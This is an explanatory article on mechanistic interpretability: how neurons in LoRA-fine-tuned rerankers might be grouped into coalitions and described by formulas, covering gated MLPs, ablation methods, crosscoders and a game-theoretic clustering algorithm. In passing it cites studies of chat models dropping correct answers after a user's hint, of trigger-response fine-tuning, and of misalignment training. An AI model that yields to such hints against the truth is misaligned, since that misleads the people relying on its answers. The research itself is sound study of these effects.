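# Describing groups of neurons in fine-tuned models by formulas and rules

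## What a neuron group is and what it means to describe one symbolically

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network, not just its inputs and outputs. Much of the work is choosing a unit to explain. Single neurons are difficult to use because a large language model has hundreds of thousands of them and few can be interpreted alone. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, adds to the difficulty because it spreads the new ability over thousands of neurons. One proposal is to find neurons that act together, treat each group as a single unit (a "meta-neuron"), and write a symbolic description of what it computes, which can be a formula, a logical rule or a short program over named quantities. The closest work to this proposal is *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2026), which looks for such groups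 in models that rank search results.

### The gated MLP

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, the residual stream, and every layer changes that vector only by adding to it. Each layer adds twice. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

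$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector. Since everything is addition, an analyst can split the final vector into the contributions of separate components.

The original MLP had two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a third matrix, a gate, and found that several of them predicted missing text slightly better. He had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". One of his variants, SwiGLU, is now the most widely adopted gated design, and *Prox* (2026) lists Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen3 among the models that use it. If $h$ is the vector that enters the MLP, the computation runs

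$$z_{up} = W_{up}h, \qquad z_{gate} = W_{gate}h,$$
$$g = \mathrm{SiLU}(z_{gate}) \odot z_{up}, \qquad \text{output} = W_{down}\,g.$$

The up and gate projections both expand $h$ into a wider vector. The function SiLU, also known as Swish, is $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to zero when $z$ is strongly negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The down projection shrinks the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it there. Each entry of $g$ is one neuron, and its value is that neuron's activation. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, every layer has 14,336 neurons, while the residual stream has 4,096 entries.

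It helps to follow one neuron through this. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it by three weight vectors, a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector, so that

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{gate,i}\cdot h)\,(w_{in,i}\cdot h),$$

and the neuron adds $a_i\,w_{out,i}$ to the residual stream. The output of the whole MLP is just the sum of these terms over all neurons, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show for the ungated case. Suppose the gate product is 2 and the input product is 3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3. With an input product of −3 it is −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. With a gate product of −4 the activation almost vanishes, whatever moderate value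 the input product has. A gated neuron is therefore a signed product and not a switch, and any description of the form "fires when X" will miss half of its behaviour. (Of the three models that Chowdhury and colleagues study, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have this design. Pythia-6.9B keeps the older MLP without a gate.)

### Why a single neuron is a poor unit

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to this definition. Two distinct concepts must each produce a large activation, and intervening on those activations must change the model's behaviour for both. The best-known examples come from image models, whose neurons are units of a different kind of network. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 that one unit near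 the output of the classifier ResNet50 was highly active for lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a combination of many neurons' activations, and each neuron helps encode many concepts. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) concludes that a single coherent description will often fail to summarise a neuron. Even so, Ferrando and colleagues consider individual neurons more likely to be meaningful than arbitrary directions, because an MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Without that function, one could rotate the MLP's inner vector, undo the rotation in the next matrix and leave the output unchanged, so no coordinate would be special.

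Polysemanticity in language models is probably less severe than some measurements suggest. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to a set of ambiguous words. In about 57% of the input pairs that activated the flagged neurons, the two inputs shared a word form and did not contain different concepts. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both a river sentence and a money sentence may only be detecting the word. The 57% figure does not carry over to ordinary text, because the inputs were selected for ambiguity, but it is a reason to distrust raw polysemanticity counts.

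A more serious challenge comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They took sentences such as "The parents…", where Llama 3.1 8B must prefer "are" to "is", and ranked the neurons by estimated influence on that preference. They then replaced the activations of all but the top-ranked neurons with their averages. Keeping around 200 neurons preserved the preference almost completely. Circuits built with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few learned features, are about as small. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look far worse because they measured the MLP's output after the down projection, which mixes the neurons together. Circuits built there were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also found a single neuron in layer 23 that mattered across 50 questions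 about state capitals. Rescaling its activation could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of cases.

Some neurons can be explained alone, but the same study also makes a fair case for describing them in groups. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the tracing method returned 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They rescaled the neurons in each cluster together. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every cluster except "state", which left the answer unchanged. When they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, for example, the model named the capital of another state. This is more an illustration than a test, since the researchers chose the neurons by hand, used one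 prompt and selected a scaling factor for each cluster. Still, Arora and colleagues list the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as a limitation, and they call for principled ways to cluster neurons and better descriptions of the clusters.

A group could also be cleaner than its members because unrelated parts of their activations can cancel. Suppose one neuron's activation is $c + u$ and another's is $c - u$, where $c$ is the quantity of interest and $u$ is something unrelated. Both neurons are polysemantic, but their average is exactly $c$. Real neurons may not cancel this exactly, and a badly chosen group will be just as mixed as the neurons in it, so the hard part is choosing which neurons to group. Chowdhury and colleagues look for coalitions whose joint effect on the model's score differs from the sum of their members' separate effects.

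### A reranker with a known answer

The running example is a reranker, a model that receives a query and a document and returns one relevance score. A search engine uses such scores to reorder the candidates that a cheaper method has fetched. Relevance itself has no agreed formula, which makes it a poor place to try out symbolic description: nobody could tell whether the formula was right. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned their models to output two quantities that do have one. The covered-query-term ratio is the share of the query's distinct words that occur in the document:

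$$\mathrm{ratio} = \frac{|\text{query terms} \cap \text{document terms}|}{|\text{query terms}|}.$$

For the query "cheap flights Oslo winter" and a document that contains every query word except "cheap", the ratio is 3/4, or 0.75. The number of times "Oslo" appears doesn't affect it.

The other target, mean term frequency divided by document length, does depend on repetition. Suppose the document has 50 words, with "flights" twice and "Oslo" and "winter" once each. The printed formula adds the counts of all query terms and divides by the length, which gives 4/50 = 0.08. The name and the accompanying text describe an average over the query terms, which would give 0.02. The two versions differ by a constant factor only when queries have the same length, so anyone who tries to recover a formula from the model needs to know which version it was trained on. Adding fifty words of unrelated text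 to the document would halve the term-frequency measure but leave the ratio at 0.75.

Chowdhury and colleagues chose these targets because they are easy to understand and in the hope that a simple task would limit polysemanticity. They do not claim that either matters most for relevance.

The formula for the target may not describe what a group of neurons inside the model computes. One group might carry the number of matched words and another the length of the query, with the division happening elsewhere. The model may also have failed to learn the target. On a sample of 43 queries with ten documents each, the mean squared error on the ratio after fine-tuning was 0.05 for Pythia, 0.52 for LLaMA and 10.94 for Mistral. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so a model that answered 0.5 every time would have an error of at most 0.25. By that standard, only Pythia had learned anything usable.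 These figures come from models trained for 0.3 of a pass through the data, while the description of the main experiments gives three passes, so the models used in the coalition analysis may have been better.

### Four kinds of description

If a group's value rises with the covered-query-term ratio, one could describe it in ordinary language as "responds when the document contains the query's words". Most automated work on neurons produces descriptions like this. In the study by Arora and colleagues, the influential layer-23 neuron was described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Such descriptions are quick to read, but they oversimplify a unit that does several things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that single-pass explanations fail to capture neurons with several meanings. Its method first splits a neuron's activations into separate modes, then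 explains each one.

An algebraic formula for the same group might be $a = 2r - 0.5$, where $r$ is the ratio. A logical rule might be that if at least three quarters of the query's words occur in the document, the value is at least 1. The rule is easier to check by eye, but it doesn't distinguish a document with three of the four words from one with all four. A program lists steps: collect the distinct query words, drop very common ones such as "the", count how many of the rest occur in the document, and divide to get the ratio. It can include conditions and loops that would be awkward in a formula, but it is longer and has more places for errors. Formulas, rules and programs all count as symbolic descriptions. The sentence does not, because it doesn't specify exactly what the group responds to or how much.

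Unlike the sentence, the formula gives an exact prediction that can be wrong. For $r = 0.75$ it gives 1.0. If the measured value is 0.4, the formula is off by 0.6 on that input, and rewording can't remove the error. Formulas can also separate hypotheses that fit the same sentence. Suppose the group follows the number of matched words, $m$, according to $a = 0.5m - 0.5$. The sentence about query words fits both this formula and the ratio formula, and the two formulas agree on all four-word queries. On an eight-word query with six matches, however, the ratio formula still gives 1.0, while the count formula gives 2.5.

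Researchers can also score sentences, but only by using a model to predict activations from them. The descriptions that Arora and colleagues used came from a method in which a language model proposes 20 candidates, another model trained for the purpose predicts the neuron's activations from each, and the candidate with the best predictions is kept. A poor score may therefore reflect a poor sentence or a poor predictor. A formula doesn't need a model to interpret it, but somebody has to decide which quantities are worth measuring, such as "distinct query words", and a formula over quantities that nobody can name explains little.

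### The order of the task

A full symbolic description of what fine-tuning added would take five steps:

1. Isolate what fine-tuning changed, so that the description concerns the new ability and not the base model.
2. Divide the affected neurons into groups.
3. Reduce each group's many activations to one value per input.
4. Find a formula, rule or program that predicts this value or its effect.
5. Test the description against the model, on inputs that played no part in finding it.

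*Hedonic Neurons* covers the first three steps. Chowdhury and colleagues use LoRA to confine fine-tuning to small corrections added to the MLPs of layers 7 to 14, divide each layer's neurons into coalitions, and take a coalition's mean activation as its value. They begin the fourth step by correlating these values with a list of quantities already known from search research. The best matches are well above those of ordinary clustering, but they only identify the closest item on the list, and the paper gives no formula for a coalition. They claim only that modelling groups as coalitions would "open a path toward" characterising them symbolically. The methods that do produce formulas and rules come mostly from other work and were developed for other kinds of unit.

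## Isolating what fine-tuning changed

A neuron in a fine-tuned reranker already had a role in the base model, so a description of its whole activation mixes that role with what fine-tuning changed. LoRA makes the two easier to separate than full fine-tuning does, because it freezes the original weights and keeps everything training adds in a separate term.

### The LoRA update and its rank limit

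For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, LoRA uses

$$\tilde W = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB^\top,$$

where $A$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $B$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the size of the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and the number $r$ is the rank. The up projection of LLaMA-3.1-8B is a 14,336 × 4,096 matrix with 58.7 million entries. At rank 8, the setting that Chowdhury and colleagues use in *Hedonic Neurons*, $A$ and $B$ together have only 147,456.

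The low rank also limits what the update can do to a single token. For an input vector $h$, the shift in the neurons' up pre-activations (their values before the gate multiplies them) is

$$\Delta z_{up} = \frac{\alpha}{r}A\,c, \qquad c = B^\top h.$$

At rank 8, $c$ has eight entries, each measuring how far $h$ points along a learned direction. Neuron $i$ shifts by $\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_k A_{ik}c_k$. Since $A$ is fixed after training, two tokens with the same $c$ get the same 14,336 shifts. The gate projection has its own $A$ and $B$, which add eight more numbers. Across layers 7 to 14, 128 numbers per token therefore determine the up and gate shifts for all 114,688 neurons.

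A rank-one update always shifts the neurons' up pre-activations in the same proportion. For example, with three neurons, $\alpha/r = 1$ and (0.5, −1, 0) as the single column of $A$, a token with $c = 2$ shifts them by +1, −2 and 0, and a token with $c = -1$ shifts them by −0.5, +1 and 0.

The eight-number limit holds for the neurons' pre-activations but not for their activations, because the effect of a shift on an activation also depends on the gate. If training adapts only the up projection and the gate products of the first two neurons are 3 and −4, then SiLU gives 2.86 and −0.07. With $c = 2$, the first neuron's up product shifts by 1 and the second's by −2, so the first activation rises by 2.86 and the second by only 0.14.

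### Eight numbers or thousands of neurons

It is tempting to skip the neurons and describe $c$, which contains everything that the update takes from the token. The trouble is that the eight numbers are not unique. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, point out that for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$AB^\top = (AM^{-1})(MB^\top).$$

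The right-hand side gives the same model, but its inner numbers are $Mc$ instead of $c$. At rank two, for example, the pair (3, 1) could be replaced by its sum and difference, (4, 2). A formula for "the third number" of a rank-8 adapter would therefore describe an arbitrary result of training. Neurons don't have this problem, because the MLP's nonlinear function rules out such remixing.

At rank one, $M$ is a single non-zero number, so only the scale and sign are undetermined. Rank one would be practical for rerankers. In *How Relevance Emerges*, Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025) fine-tuned three models on MS MARCO, a collection of web queries and passages, at ranks 1, 2, 8 and 32. They measured NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. On the TREC 2019 test queries, LLaMA scored 0.7514 at rank 1 and 0.7615 at rank 8.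 Pythia scored 0.7453 and 0.7490, and Mistral scored higher at rank 1 (0.7277) than at rank 8 (0.6859).

A unique number can still be hard to interpret. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-one adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. The adapter produces one number per token for each adapted matrix, 448 in all. It recovered 73 to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. A language model then read the 64 contexts where each number was largest and judged 22% of the numbers to have one clear meaning, about the same rate as for ordinary MLP neurons. Ward and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers, and 62% of its roughly 2,000 features passed the same test. Both results rest on a language model's reading of top examples, and the causal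 evidence is weak. When Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model along the adapter's directions, visible effects took more than 50 times the normal magnitude, and they call the outcome inconclusive.

Masiak and colleagues keep a higher rank and instead remove the ambiguity with an adapter that sets negative inner numbers to zero and then keeps only the $k$ largest for each token. One can still reorder these numbers or rescale them all together, but not mix them. They trained models to give a fixed response to a trigger and searched for the smallest set of inner numbers that was both necessary and sufficient for that response. The sparse adapters needed fewer than ordinary LoRA in all 30 matched comparisons. For adapters on nine layers of gemma-2-2b, the median was 7.4% of the inner numbers, compared with 69.4% for ordinary LoRA. They did not examine what the individual numbers mean.

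Movement in the adapter's weights is also a poor guide to what fine-tuning changed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked the rotation of a low-rank adapter vector while training alternately misaligned and realigned a model. A spike in rotation at step 200 did not correlate with the misalignment scores.

For a rank-8 reranker, then, it is better to describe the neurons. The eight numbers are still useful for checking any formula for how a neuron's new weights shift its pre-activation. That shift depends on the token only through those numbers, so a quantity that cannot be computed from them is the wrong one to use.

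### Zeroing, averaging and reverting a neuron

Researchers measure what a neuron contributes by replacing its activation and observing what changes. The result depends on the replacement value. For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 on some input to the tuned model, replacing it with the neuron's average over many inputs, 4.8, lowers it by 0.2. Replacing it with the value the neuron would give on this input with its old weights, 4.6, lowers it by 0.4.

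| Operation | Activation afterwards | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | −5 | What does the model lose without this neuron? |
| Averaging | 4.8 | −0.2 | How much does its response to this particular input matter? |
| Reverting | 4.6 | −0.4 | What did the change to its own weights add? |

Zeroing can also give later layers values they never normally receive, which may alone cause some of the damage. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) chose reverting in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* because they wanted to measure the value of fine-tuning a component, not the harm from destroying it.

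Chowdhury and colleagues revert neurons too, restoring the base values of a neuron's LoRA-adapted weights and leaving all other parameters unchanged. Nijasure and colleagues also restore base weights, though they call this "zeroing out" layers. Ward and colleagues set the adapter's inner numbers to zero, which also amounts to reverting because the frozen weights stay in effect. To estimate how two neurons interact, the preprint of *Hedonic Neurons* by Chowdhury and colleagues multiplies a second derivative by the neurons' raw activations, which fits zeroing, while the published version uses each neuron's change from the base model, which fits reverting.

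Reverting can miss a neuron that the new ability relies on. If fine-tuning hardly changed the neuron's weights, reverting them will have almost no effect, while zeroing the neuron could be very damaging.

### New weights or changed input

Suppose the neuron in the table had an activation of 4 in the base model. It now gives 5, but reverting its weights only brings it down to 4.6. The other 0.6 comes from its input, which earlier tuned layers have altered. If $a$ is the neuron's function with old weights, $\tilde a$ the function with new ones, and $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the inputs in the base and tuned models, then

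$$\tilde a(\tilde h) - a(h) = \underbrace{[\tilde a(\tilde h) - a(\tilde h)]}_{\text{its own new weights}} + \underbrace{[a(\tilde h) - a(h)]}_{\text{its changed input}}.$$

The measurement requires a run of each model and one extra calculation, in which the tuned model's input is fed to the base model's weights. In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) do this for entire layers. They pass the tuned model's residual stream through the base and tuned versions of each layer, and call the difference between the outputs the fine-tuning component. The base layer's output and this component add up exactly to the tuned layer's output, whatever the layer computes. Making the component larger or smaller changed the models' behaviour, with gains of up to 5% on some tasks of a general knowledge test.

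Nuti and colleagues test the new weights on the tuned model's input, which suits the question of what those weights do inside the tuned model. An analyst could also split the change by testing them on the base model's input, but the result would usually differ because a gated neuron multiplies two quantities.

*Hedonic Neurons* calculates a neuron's change by subtracting its base activation from its tuned activation, but does not specify whether the base weights receive the base model's input or the tuned model's. If LoRA changes only the MLPs of layers 7 to 14, this makes no difference in layer 7, where the MLP gets the same input in both models. But layer 14 comes after seven tuned layers, so a difference between two complete runs would include changes from those earlier layers, which would remain if the neuron's own weights were reverted.

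Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found the same limit with attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. They studied how chat models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B", and replaced the query and output weights of the heads responsible with the base model's. The models still followed hints about as often as before. Because the restored heads still take their input from the tuned model's altered residual stream, Gupta and colleagues conclude only that the difference between the models is not in these particular weights.

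### How the reranker studies chose their layers

*Hedonic Neurons* bases its choice of layers on two earlier studies by the same group. The first, *Probing Ranking LLMs* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan, 2024), looked for 19 standard search quantities in four fine-tuned rerankers. For 500 queries with up to 100 documents each, it averaged activations over the tokens of each input and fitted a sparse regression from every layer's activations to every quantity. (Its "neurons" are entries of the residual stream after the MLP, not channels inside the MLP.) In the 7B Llama-2 reranker, four quantities had an $R^2$, the share of variation that the regression explains, above 0.85 in at least one layer: the number and the ratio of covered query terms, mean length-normalised term frequency, and the variance of a rarity-weighted term frequency. For the two coverage quantities, $R^2$ was between 0.95 and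 0.98 in all four models. Ten quantities, including document length and the sum of term frequencies, had an $R^2$ below 0.1 in the final layer.

These results show that the information is present, but they are weak grounds for choosing layers 7 to 14. The fit for the four successful quantities keeps rising through the last layer. The residual stream also accumulates what earlier layers write, so a good fit in one layer does not show that the computation happens there. Because the regressions used fine-tuned models, they cannot show that fine-tuning added the information. The probing study by Chowdhury and colleagues itself warns that such results are correlational.

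The stronger evidence comes from *How Relevance Emerges*. Nijasure and colleagues fine-tuned only the MLPs, then restored the base weights in selected layers. LLaMA scored 0.1855 before fine-tuning, 0.7497 with all its updates, and 0.6678 with only the updates in layers 5 to 15, so these eleven layers preserve about 85% of the gain. Keeping the same layers gave much less convincing scores for Mistral (0.5559) and Pythia (0.5895), though Pythia reached 0.7463 with layers 0 to 15. Removing the down-projection updates from all layers lowered LLaMA's score only slightly, to 0.7373, which supports a focus on the up and gate projections.

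When Nijasure and colleagues tuned both attention and MLPs in a LLaMA reranker, it scored 0.7655. Keeping only the MLP updates lowered the score to 0.4341, while keeping only the attention updates lowered it to 0.5987, so the MLP updates alone don't account for the reranker's new ability. Yet training only the MLPs recovered up to 98% of the score from tuning both. This restriction appears to make the MLPs learn to do work that attention would otherwise share.

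Perlman and colleagues later examined the attention updates of RankLLaMA-7B, a reranker built on Llama 2. They kept all MLP updates and restored the base attention weights everywhere except in a window of six layers. Windows between layers 10 and 18 scored more than 0.4 above the base model, out of a total gain of 0.712. The 0.4 includes the effect of the MLP updates alone, so it overstates what the attention updates in those windows contributed. Leaving out the attention updates in this region also hurt performance most, which is better evidence that the region matters. The test was small and fairly easy, with 50 queries and randomly chosen irrelevant documents.

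So the middle of the network is a reasonable place to look, but its boundaries are not precise. *Hedonic Neurons* cites the earlier finding as layers 5 to 14 and studies layers 7 to 14. It also reports a score of 0.7497 for its LLaMA reranker, the same score that Nijasure and colleagues report for MLP updates in every layer. The number may come from that older model, in which case it doesn't show how well a model tuned only in layers 7 to 14 can rank.

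### New mechanisms or old ones with new weights

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing mechanisms, a symbolic description could be the base model's formula with a changed coefficient. That formula will be of little help if fine-tuning creates new mechanisms.

Gupta and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence for re-weighting. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The 200 unrelated examples seem too few to have built this behaviour from nothing. Resetting eight heads, identified in a different fine-tuned version of the same base, reversed 54 to 73% of the switched answers. A later reinforcement-learning stage, which rewards a model for good outputs, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons.

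Other results suggest that fine-tuning adds new structure. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) estimated the circuit that Mistral-7B would have after tuning on one grammatical task, and described parts of it as absent from the base parameters. This is weak evidence, because the circuit is a prediction and covers a single task. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model failed to reconstruct what the adapter contributed, and that the adapter's features lay at about 74° to the base model's at every rank. The failed reconstruction is a good reason for caution when reusing base-model tools. The angle is weaker evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

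The training method seems to matter too. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), supervised fine-tuning reorganised the model broadly and made a new set of heads critical. Reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the base circuit at the peak score on the new task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised LoRA tuning roughly halves the size of the circuit behind a behaviour, which could mean either that a few old components grew stronger or that new ones replaced many old ones. Rerankers learn from labelled examples, so the mixed evidence from supervised tuning is probably more relevant to them than the evidence from reinforcement learning.

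Model diffing tries to settle the question feature by feature. One tool for it is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of features for both models. In the version that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets out, one encoder reads the base model's activations and another the tuned model's. The crosscoder averages the two results and keeps only the largest values, $z$. Separate decoders then rebuild each model's activations from the same $z$:

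$$\hat x^{base} = W_d^{base}z, \qquad \hat x^{ft} = W_d^{ft}z.$$

Every feature $i$ therefore has two decoder vectors, and their lengths show how much each model uses it:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{base}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{ft}\rVert}.$$

A feature is shared if $R_i$ is near 0.5, used only by the base model if it is near 1, and new if it is near 0. For example, lengths of 0.2 and 1.8 give an $R_i$ of 0.1.

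That reading can be wrong for features that fine-tuning only strengthened. Many crosscoders use an L1 penalty on the total size of the features' contributions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that if a feature contributes less in the base model than in the chat model, this penalty can shrink its base decoder vector to zero, which makes the feature look new. Most of the apparently chat-only features had this or a related problem. *Delta-Crosscoder* avoids the L1 penalty by keeping a fixed number of the largest values instead. But even a correctly labelled feature is a direction in activation space, and does not identify which neurons in an MLP produce it together.

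## Dividing a layer into groups that act together

A layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which form about 103 million pairs and too many larger groups to test. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury and colleagues score only the pairs, then build coalitions from them with an algorithm from game theory. They treat each layer separately and put every neuron in exactly one coalition.

### Two ways to score a pair

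The cheaper score, orthogonal co-activation, multiplies the dissimilarity of two neurons' output vectors by the correlation of their activations:

$$\phi_{OCA}(i,j) = \bigl(1 - |\cos(w_{out,i},\, w_{out,j})|\bigr)\,\rho(a_i, a_j).$$

The score is based on the idea that neurons with correlated activations probably process the same pattern, and that neurons with different output vectors contribute different things to the residual stream. If the correlation is 0.8 and the cosine between the output vectors is 0.1, the score is 0.72. With a cosine of 0.9, the score falls to 0.08, because the second neuron mostly repeats the first. Since most output vectors are nearly perpendicular, the score for most pairs will be close to the correlation.

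The other score, pairwise ablation synergy, is based on what happens to the model's score $\ell$ when one reverts neuron $i$, neuron $j$, or both:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \ell - \ell_{-i} - \ell_{-j} + \ell_{-ij}.$$

The pair score is the average of $\Delta_{ij}$ over many inputs. Three invented pairs illustrate what it measures:

| Pair | Intact | Without $i$ | Without $j$ | Without both | $\Delta_{ij}$ |
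|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions of 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Each neuron useless without the other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each neuron a backup for the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

So the formula gives a positive value to neurons that depend on each other and a negative value to backups. This fits Chowdhury and colleagues' explanation that synergistic neurons "produce information neither could alone", but contradicts another they give, that a positive value means joint ablation changes the score by more than the separate ablations combined. Removing both neurons of the interdependent pair lowers the score by 1, while removing each separately lowers it by 2 in total. Joint removal has the larger effect only for the backups. The preprint also puts a minus sign in front of the pair score, which would make the method favour backups instead.

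The sign affects how the neurons are later described. A product or an "and" fits two neurons that depend on each other, while an "or" fits two that back each other up.

A pair score also misses some larger groups. If any one of three neurons can carry a signal alone, removing one or two of them changes nothing, and all three pairs score zero. Only removing all three shows that they belong together. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out such higher-order interactions.

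Measuring every pair exactly would take far too many runs, so they use the approximation

$$\phi_{PAS}(i,j) \approx \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}\,\Delta a_i\,\Delta a_j\right],$$

where $\Delta a_i$ is the neuron's change from the base model. The second derivative measures how much the effect of one activation depends on the other. Because the formula also multiplies by both changes, the neurons that fine-tuning changed most tend to get the largest scores, positive or negative.

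### From pairs to coalitions

A hedonic game, which Drèze and Greenberg introduced in economics in 1980, consists of players who each rank the groups they could join. The ranking depends only on who else is in the group. Neurons have no wishes, of course, and a "preference" here is just a comparison of two numbers. The utility of a group $S$ for neuron $i$ is its average pair score with its three best partners in that group:

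$$u_i(S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \in Ch(i,S)} \phi_{ij}.$$

If a neuron's pair scores within a group are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5, its utility is 0.6. The fourth score doesn't affect the utility, however low it is. If two groups contain the same best partners for a neuron, the smaller group ranks higher.

A group blocks a partition if every one of its members would have a higher utility in that group than in its present coalition. A partition is core stable if no group blocks it. Since each neuron could belong to $2^{n-1}$ different groups, nobody can check this for a whole layer. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker property, PAC stability (short for "probably approximately correct"), which Sliwinski and Zick applied to hedonic games in 2017. A partition $\hat\pi$ is ε-PAC stable if a group $S$ drawn at random from a chosen distribution $D$ rarely blocks it:

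$$\Pr_{S \sim D}\bigl[S \text{ blocks } \hat\pi\bigr] \le \varepsilon.$$

The algorithm is supposed to find such a partition with probability at least $1-\delta$. Chowdhury and colleagues set both ε and δ to 0.1. It works as follows:

1. Draw 800,000 candidate groups of 2 to 10 neurons and keep the 80,000 with the highest utility.
2. For every neuron, find the candidate group in which its utility is highest, and note its three best partners there (or all of them, if there are fewer).
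3. Draw an arrow from every neuron to each of these partners.
4. Look for a set of neurons in which one can get from any member to any other by following arrows, and from which no arrow leads out. Graph theory calls this a closed sink component.
5. Make this set a coalition, remove its neurons, and repeat with the rest, drawing new candidates when the old ones run out.

Suppose there are five neurons, A to E, and each has one partner instead of three. The pair AB scores 0.9, CD scores 0.7, DE scores 0.6, and all other pairs score less. A and B have arrows to each other, as do C and D. E has an arrow to D, but D has no arrow back. {A, B} and {C, D} are therefore closed, and the algorithm removes them one after the other, leaving E alone.

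This outcome is stable. The group {D, E} would raise E's utility from 0 to 0.6 but lower D's from 0.7 to 0.6, so it does not block. {C, D, E} doesn't block either, because C and D would gain nothing from adding E. But a stable division isn't necessarily the right one for interpretation. D and E are connected nearly as strongly as C and D, and if they compute something together, no description of {C, D} or of E alone will capture it. Chowdhury and colleagues list the lack of overlap between groups as a limitation and suggest a variant of the game that would allow overlap.

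Coalitions can grow much larger than the ten-neuron limit on candidate groups, because arrows from different candidate groups form chains. Two members of a large coalition may never have appeared in the same candidate group, and their pair score may be negative. A coalition of two is possible only if each neuron's best candidate group was exactly that pair.

### How much the stability guarantee is worth

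The guarantee holds only if the algorithm draws enough candidates. The preprint by Chowdhury and colleagues gives the required number per round as

$$O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{n}{\delta}\right),$$

where the $O$ leaves out an unknown constant. With $n = 14{,}336$ and a constant of 1, this comes to about 24 billion. They drew 800,000, about 30,000 times fewer. The published version only promises that a number polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$ is enough. Bounds of this kind are often much larger than necessary, so the partition may still be stable, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

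The shortage of candidates also limits which partners the algorithm can find. If sizes from 2 to 10 are equally likely, a candidate contains about 18 pairs on average, and 800,000 candidates contain about 15 million. Two given neurons therefore have only about a 13% chance of appearing together in at least one candidate. For most neurons, no candidate in the first round includes both the neuron and its best partner in the layer.

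It is also unclear why the method needs samples. Sampling is useful when the players' preferences are unknown, but here the algorithm receives the complete table of pair scores as input, so it could look up every neuron's three best partners directly. Comparing the method with a version without sampling would show how much of the partition depends on which candidates were sampled.

Even a partition that satisfies the guarantee may not be good. Suppose someone divides the layer at random into groups of 28. For a sampled pair to block, each neuron would have to be a better match for the other than the average of the other's three best current partners. It would at least have to beat the third best of the other's 27 partners, which has a probability of 3 in 28, or about 11%. Larger candidate groups would block even less often, because every member would have to improve at once. If candidates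 of all sizes are equally likely, fewer than 10% would probably block, so this random partition would already count as stable with ε = 0.1.

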